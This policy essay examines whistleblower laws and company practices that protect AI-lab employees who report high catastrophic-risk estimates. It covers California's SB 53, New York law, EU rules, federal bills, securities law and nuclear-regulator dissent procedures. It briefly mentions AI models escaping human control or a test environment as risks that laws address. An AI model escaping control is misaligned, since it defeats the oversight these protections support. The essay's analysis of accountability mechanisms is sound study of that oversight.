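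A threshold based on the size of the harm can cover a 3% chance of 60 deaths but not a 90% chance of 40 deaths, although the second danger would kill 20 times as many people on average. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the harm must also come about in one of three ways: the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes human control. An OpenAI employee who feared that customers would use Astra to attack a power grid would not be protected, because people would be directing the attack.

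Only "covered employees" can report a danger that breaks no law. These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluator who tests models for dangerous abilities almost certainly qualifies. Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6 deliberately included people from general research and infrastructure, and some of them might not qualify. Contractors do not qualify, although developers often hire them to attack their models in safety tests. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to the bill had narrowed eligibility.

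But every employee can report a violation of SB 53 itself, and the Act forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose a company's evaluators privately give a median estimate of 3%, and the company publishes a grade of "very low" and says its experts agree. Any employee could report this to the state's attorney general. The company could reply that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith, which the Act accepts as an excuse, or that 3% is very low. It could make the second argument only because it published no range for the grade. Defining "very low" as below 0.1% would make a developer's reports more useful but also make misstatements easier to prove, so its lawyers may prefer to leave the term undefined.

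SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) outlines the accompanying duties, which include monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly summaries to directors. A manager therefore can't easily hide an alarming estimate. However, LawAI found that the Act requires only good faith to use the channel but reasonable cause for protection from retaliation. An employee whose 3% estimate is a sincere hunch can submit it, but may have no claim if the company works out who sent it and fires them.

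The state also receives estimates from the companies. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), developers must submit summaries of the risks from their own use of their models every three months or on another reasonable schedule, and have considerable discretion over the contents. The California Legislature exempted both these summaries and employees' reports from public records requests. The exemption makes it safer to write a frank number, but it also prevents outsiders from comparing what a company told the state with what its employees reported. State officials can make that comparison, though LawAI notes that the office receiving the summaries has no clear power to make a company change anything.

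The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating. Anthropic, whose August revenue was running at about $65 billion a year, takes in that much in about five seconds. A lawsuit is a more serious threat because the employee can seek damages and a court order, and the company has to prove that it would have acted the same way without the report.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes nearly the same duties on developers as California's law, but whistleblowers must rely on New York's general labour law. That law offers better protection to an employee who reports an estimate of 3%, because it covers employees, former employees and individual contractors who reasonably believe that the employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It sets no minimum number of deaths and isn't limited to safety staff. However,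 its geographic reach is a weakness, because the largest American developers have their headquarters in California.

### Europe

The European Union's whistleblower directive covers more people than either state law, including job applicants and colleagues who help a whistleblower, but it protects only reports about breaches of EU law. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", its term for large-scale harms. An employee who thinks a risk should be put at 3% has no breach to report if the company assessed it properly, but may have one if the company left out a test result that supports that figure.

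The EU's Code of Practice for such models addresses the incentives more directly. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, while Meta refused. Its measure on risk culture gives examples of a healthy culture: risk staff have enough independence, and the right incentives, to assess risks without bias; anonymous surveys find that employees feel comfortable raising concerns; and the company does not retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe. The last example would cover a 3% estimate even if nobody had broken a law. However, because these are examples, a signatory need not adopt all of them, and an employee who lost their job could not easily enforce the code in court.

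### Federal proposals

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. The Office of Sen. Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) describes a bill that would create one for AI. The text published by the U.S. Congress covers reports of illegal conduct and of "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

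The "substantial and specific danger" test has protected federal employees for decades. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a looming catastrophe. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), an appeals court sided with the head of the US Park Police, who had told a newspaper that thin patrols were making a highway more dangerous. The court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be, and excluded dangers that would arise only under speculative or improbable conditions.

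An employer's lawyer would argue that 3% is improbable by definition, and the employee's lawyer would answer that nobody would board an aircraft with a 3% chance of crashing. The outcome might depend on how specific the estimate is. An employee might report "a 3% chance that this model, released in June, helps someone make a nerve agent, because the filter failed these four tests", which identifies a product, a date and a mechanism. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade covers every developer's future models, so a court could easily find it too general to be "specific".

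The words "failure to appropriately respond" make the bill harder for employees to use. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, argue that an employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly, which no comparable federal law requires. The bill does not define an appropriate response. If an employee reports a 3% risk of catastrophe and the company holds a meeting, adds a paragraph to its risk report and launches on schedule, the company can argue that it responded appropriately. Gitau and colleagues recommend deleting the phrase.

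Under the bill, an employee would have to show only that the report contributed to the dismissal, and could win reinstatement, double back pay and compensation. But Gitau and colleagues warn that the law on unvested shares is unsettled. Suppose a company fires a senior employee who earns $400,000 a year and has $3 million in unvested shares, and the employee wins in court a year later. Double back pay would come to $800,000, but the employee would have lost $3.4 million in salary and shares. Unless the court also restored the shares or compensated for them, the employee would still be $2.6 million worse off.

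The bill would also leave out many outside evaluators. A researcher at an independent testing organisation may see that a developer reported its results selectively, or set up a test that was bound to understate what a model can do. These researchers often work in unpaid partnerships, so the developer is neither their employer nor their client. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone with access to an unreleased system under a written agreement. They would also add fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue, or about $650 million for Anthropic based on its August figures.

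In June 2026, Senators Grassley and Coons proposed nearly the same protections in an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The table compares these proposals with the laws in force.

| Rule | Does it cover a danger when no law has been broken? | Main obstacle for someone who says 3% | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for staff responsible for serious risks | The 50-person or $1 billion threshold | In force |
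| New York labour law | Yes | Showing that the danger is "substantial and specific" | In force |
| EU whistleblower directive | No | Finding a breach of the AI Act | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes | Showing that the company failed to respond | In a Senate committee, according to PolicySoup |
| Defence-bill amendment | Yes | Much the same | Proposed in June, with no public sign that it has become law |

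Newer bills on frontier AI seem to add little protection for whistleblowers. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, with a section against retaliation. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* called that section the draft's best-thought-out provision because it covered the whole industry and employees could not sign away their rights. In July, the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which appears to leave the section out. The bill covered only one part of the draft, on audits and transparency, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

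The draft would also have restricted state laws on frontier AI for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Most employees can use SB 53 only to report violations of SB 53's own rules, so a federal law that displaced those rules would leave them with less to report.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three later proposals, none of which overrides stronger state laws: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. The comparison does not mention whistleblowers, and neither does the announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act. That act could still help, because it would put government evaluators inside AI companies. An employee could take an unwelcome number to an official who had already seen the test results. Without protection from retaliation, though, the employee would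 risk being punished if the company found out.

### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic's employees gained another federal protection when its shares began trading in November. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects staff of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes. An estimate of 3% would not qualify alone, but a report that the company tells investors the risk is very low while its own evaluators put it at 3% might. OpenAI's staff will not have this protection until their company lists.

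The Act's early record was poor. Senators Leahy and Grassley, who wrote its whistleblower section, complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many of them because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the protection to those employees in 2010.

One Sarbanes-Oxley case involved an employee in a position much like an AI evaluator's. Trevor Murray was a research strategist at the bank UBS, and securities rules required him to certify that his published reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that leaders of the bank's trading desk were pressing him to skew his research, and the bank dismissed him soon afterwards. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that employees in his position don't have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. The next year, an appeals court threw out his jury award because of how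 the judge had instructed the jury.

Murray had a case because the certification rule made pressure on his opinion a possible violation. The people who draft an AI developer's risk report sign no such certificate. If they did, an evaluator whose manager changed 3% to "very low" could refuse to sign, and firing the evaluator for refusing would be legally risky. A certificate would not help an evaluator who had already lowered the number to avoid an argument.

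Securities law gives companies some reason to take internal estimates seriously when they describe their risks. Anthropic's October filing warns of existential risks, which makes it hard for shareholders to say they weren't told, but the warning does not rule out every claim. In a 2021 case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, an appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by describing a problem as something that might happen when it already has. A developer is open to the same objection if it warns that its models "could" escape a test environment after one of them has.

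A lone dissenter has much less effect on what the company must disclose. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court considered when an honest opinion in a share offering can still mislead. In one of its examples, a company may state its belief that its conduct is legal without mentioning that one junior lawyer has doubts, because six senior lawyers agree with the company. By the same reasoning, a company could probably describe a risk as "very low" when one evaluator in seven puts it at 3%, but not when most of them do. The number of staff who give the unwelcome estimate therefore matters legally, so it is more important that worried employees answer at all.

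The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also forbids companies, including private ones, from using contracts to stop people from reporting possible violations to it. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties when those penalties exceed $1 million. Someone whose warning prevents a catastrophe gets no such reward, because a disaster that never happens leads to no penalty.

### What happened to people who exposed fraud

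Financial rewards seem to matter a good deal. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of the cases, more than the SEC did. In healthcare, where the False Claims Act lets whistleblowers keep a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

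In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the person reported being fired, resigning under pressure or having their duties substantially changed as a result of speaking up. This figure probably overstates the danger of speaking up in general, because it leaves out people who raised a problem quietly and saw the company fix it. It also relies on the employees' own accounts, and an employee whose relations with management were already bad may have been more willing to go public. But an AI evaluator who reads about these cases won't hear about the problems that were fixed quietly either, and so may still be deterred.

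An employee who reports fraud is easier to vindicate than one who reports a risk estimate, because investigators can check the accounts and find that money is missing. A year without a catastrophe does not vindicate an evaluator who estimated the risk at 3%, and future employers may remember the evaluator as someone who caused trouble over something that didn't happen.

### When an estimate becomes evidence

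Protection for the employee does nothing about the company's fear that victims' lawyers will one day use a written estimate against it in court.

An internal risk estimate can become costly evidence against the company. In a 1973 memo, General Motors engineer Edward Ivey estimated that up to 500 people a year died in fuel-fed fires in the company's cars. He valued each life at $200,000 and divided the total by 41 million vehicles, which put the cost at about $2.40 a car. Lawyers for six people burned in a Chevrolet used the memo at a trial in 1999, and the jury awarded $4.9 billion, which the judge later cut to about $1.2 billion.

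Fear of such documents also affected what GM's employees wrote down. A 2008 training presentation told them to avoid dozens of words, including "defect", "safety" and "Kevorkianesque", and to write factual phrases such as "does not perform to design". Regulators published it in 2014, after GM had taken about a decade to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch that caused more than 100 deaths. An investigation commissioned by the company found that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the lawyers didn't want any. As a result, there was often no written estimate of the danger that anyone could ask them to lower.

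An AI developer still has reasons to write estimates down. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk, and a company that never asked its staff about that risk would look careless to a jury. A moderate, well-reasoned estimate could also help the company's defence. The danger for staff is that the company asks for the estimate in a form that can't embarrass it, such as a box marked "below 50%".

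Lawyers can shield some estimates by running the estimation exercise themselves, because courts protect confidential legal advice. The company would then hesitate to show the numbers to METR or other outside reviewers, since sharing them could end the protection. Legislators could instead shield staff estimates by law, as they have shielded some safety records in aviation and medicine. American courts cannot admit the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in damages suits, and a 2005 law shields some hospital safety reviews. Such a law for staff estimates would remove much of the lawyers' reason to discourage numbers. Victims would object that it hides the best evidence that a company knew about the risk. Limiting the shield to estimates that the company had promptly given to a regulator would partly address this objection.

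Liability rules matter too, because what the company knew is central to an ordinary negligence case. Hashim and colleagues say the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. If that liability did not depend on fault, victims would not need to prove that anyone had foreseen the harm, and a written 3% risk estimate would matter less, except where a jury could add punitive damages.

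### Company policies and anonymous answers

Companies can protect employees who report unwelcome risk estimates without waiting for legislation. The simplest measure is to publish the rules for raising a concern. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades developers on safety, found in July 2025 that no other leading developer had published its whistleblowing policy in full. Stock exchanges require listed companies to publish a code of conduct that protects people who report misconduct, but an employee who estimates a 3% risk of catastrophe is not reporting misconduct. Anthropic's 2024 scaling policy promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy, but a risk estimate is not a report of a breach either.

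A clear policy on what staff may tell an outside reviewer makes them less afraid of breaking a rule they don't know about. In the earlier example of an OpenAI employee with $3 million in unvested awards, speaking frankly had an expected cost of $100,000 because of the risk of dismissal. If the policy halved that risk, the expected cost would fall to $50,000. The policy would not change how a manager feels about a delayed launch. Companies may also worry that precise rules show a determined leaker exactly how much they can reveal without breaking them.

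Anonymous surveys go further, because a manager can't hold a number against someone without knowing who gave it. But in a group of 16, a few questions about team and experience would identify almost everyone. One solution, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, is to add chance to the answers. Suppose a company asks, "Do you think the risk from this launch is above 3%?" Each employee privately rolls a die, answers "yes" after a one or a two whatever they believe, and answers honestly otherwise. If *t* is the share who really believe yes, the expected share who answer yes is

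*s* = 1/3 + (2/3)*t*

so the company can estimate *t* as 1.5 × (*s* − 1/3). If 20% of staff believe yes, about 47% will say so. A manager who saw one person's "yes" would know only that there was a 43% chance that the person meant it.

The added randomness makes the result less precise. With 400 employees, the standard error for that 20% is about 3.7 percentage points, compared with 2 points for direct answers. With 16 employees, it is about 19 points, so the method would have been useless for Anthropic's surveys. The method also prevents anyone from asking respondents for their evidence. And an employee with a large shareholding can slant an anonymous answer as easily as a signed one.

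### Who the risk staff report to

If evaluators report to the executive responsible for the launch, that executive also decides their pay. Moving them under someone else weakens the link between a high estimate and a poor review. American banking regulations offer a model. They require the chief risk officer of a large bank holding company to report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, and they require the officer's pay to be consistent with giving an objective assessment of risk.

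An AI developer could copy both rules. It could pay the people who sign its risk reports in cash, or in shares that they can't sell for several years, so that a two-week delay would barely affect their pay. Long-held shares would still fall in value if a delay did lasting damage to the company. Keeping evaluators outside the product organisation also has a drawback, because they hear about changes later and may know less about the model. Joshua Achiam's warning that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to meetings also applies here.

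An internal audit function would check whether the process worked as described. Internal auditors are employees who report to the board instead of management. Jonas Schuett argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that internal auditors could give directors a more accurate view of the risks and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, though internal auditors usually concentrate on finance.

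Auditors could check a published result without knowing whether the right number was 3% or 0.3%. They could compare it with the original survey forms and ask why the company had contacted only the employees who answered yes. An auditor who did this for Opus 4.6 might have found, months before METR did, that one of the five had never directly answered the follow-up question. Staff who expect such a check have less reason to distort a summary, but it does little about an estimate that an employee skewed before filling in the form. Ten auditors at $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year, less than 0.01% of Anthropic's revenue. It would be harder to find people who understand both auditing and AI and don't mind becoming unpopular with their colleagues.

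### Dissents that reach the board

A company could also let any employee who disagrees with a risk grade attach a short dissent to the report, and send both to the directors. This changes the directors' incentives more than the employee's, because a director who has read an employee's 3% estimate and the reasons for it can't later claim ignorance of the risk. Under Delaware law, which governs many American companies, directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks central to the business. In 2019 the state's supreme court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no system for hearing about food safety.

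For the same reason, managers may try to stop dissents before they reach the board. If a manager privately asked an employee to "sort this out informally," that would be hard to prove. SB 53's quarterly summaries help because the company can't legally withhold a report made through the anonymous channel from any director except one the report accuses.

More readers also mean more chances of a leak. If each reader has a 1% chance of leaking a document, the chance of a leak is about 10% with ten readers and about 39% with 50. A dissent can usually give the number and the main reason without the technical details an attacker would want.

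Employees can also file dissents strategically. A dissent protects its author from blame if something goes wrong, as high estimates do in general. Suppose filing one takes $500 worth of time and goodwill, and being on record would prevent $100,000 in damage to the employee's career after a serious incident. Filing is then in the employee's interest whenever the chance of an incident is above 0.5%, even if they think the launch is the right decision. If all 50 evaluators reasoned this way, the board would receive 50 dissents and learn almost nothing from them. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work might also file a dissent so that the dismissal looks like retaliation. Gitau and colleagues' proposal would make this more tempting, because courts would presume retaliation when a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report, although the company could rebut the presumption with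 evidence.

The company could discourage dissents filed only for protection from blame by requiring each one to include a probability, the evidence for it and a nearer-term event that would count against it. Employees with a real worry have probably done most of this work already, so the requirement would mainly burden those who only want protection.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear plants, has a formal procedure for employees who disagree with an official position. The employee files a "differing professional opinion", and a panel examines it and writes a report. At least one member of the panel comes from a list the employee suggests. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal to a higher official. The agency may publish the file if the employee agrees. Employees at AI developers usually argue on an internal message board instead, where nobody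 has to give a written answer.

Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure in July 2013. He argued that the plant should stop operating until its owner showed that important equipment could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. The panel disagreed with him, and the agency rejected his appeal in September 2014. The plant kept running throughout. Peck got a reasoned reply that outsiders could read, but the case took 14 months. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview only two months apart, so a developer would need a panel that could answer within days. It would also need a rule on whether a launch waits for the answer, because waiting lets one stubborn employee impose a costly delay, while going ahead means the answer may come too late to prevent harm.

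The NRC also bars many of its employees from owning shares in the companies they regulate, so the people who judged Peck's opinion had no financial interest in keeping the plant open. An AI developer would find this advantage hard to copy, because the employee who dissents, the colleagues on the panel and the executive who decides would probably all own shares in the company that wants to launch the model.
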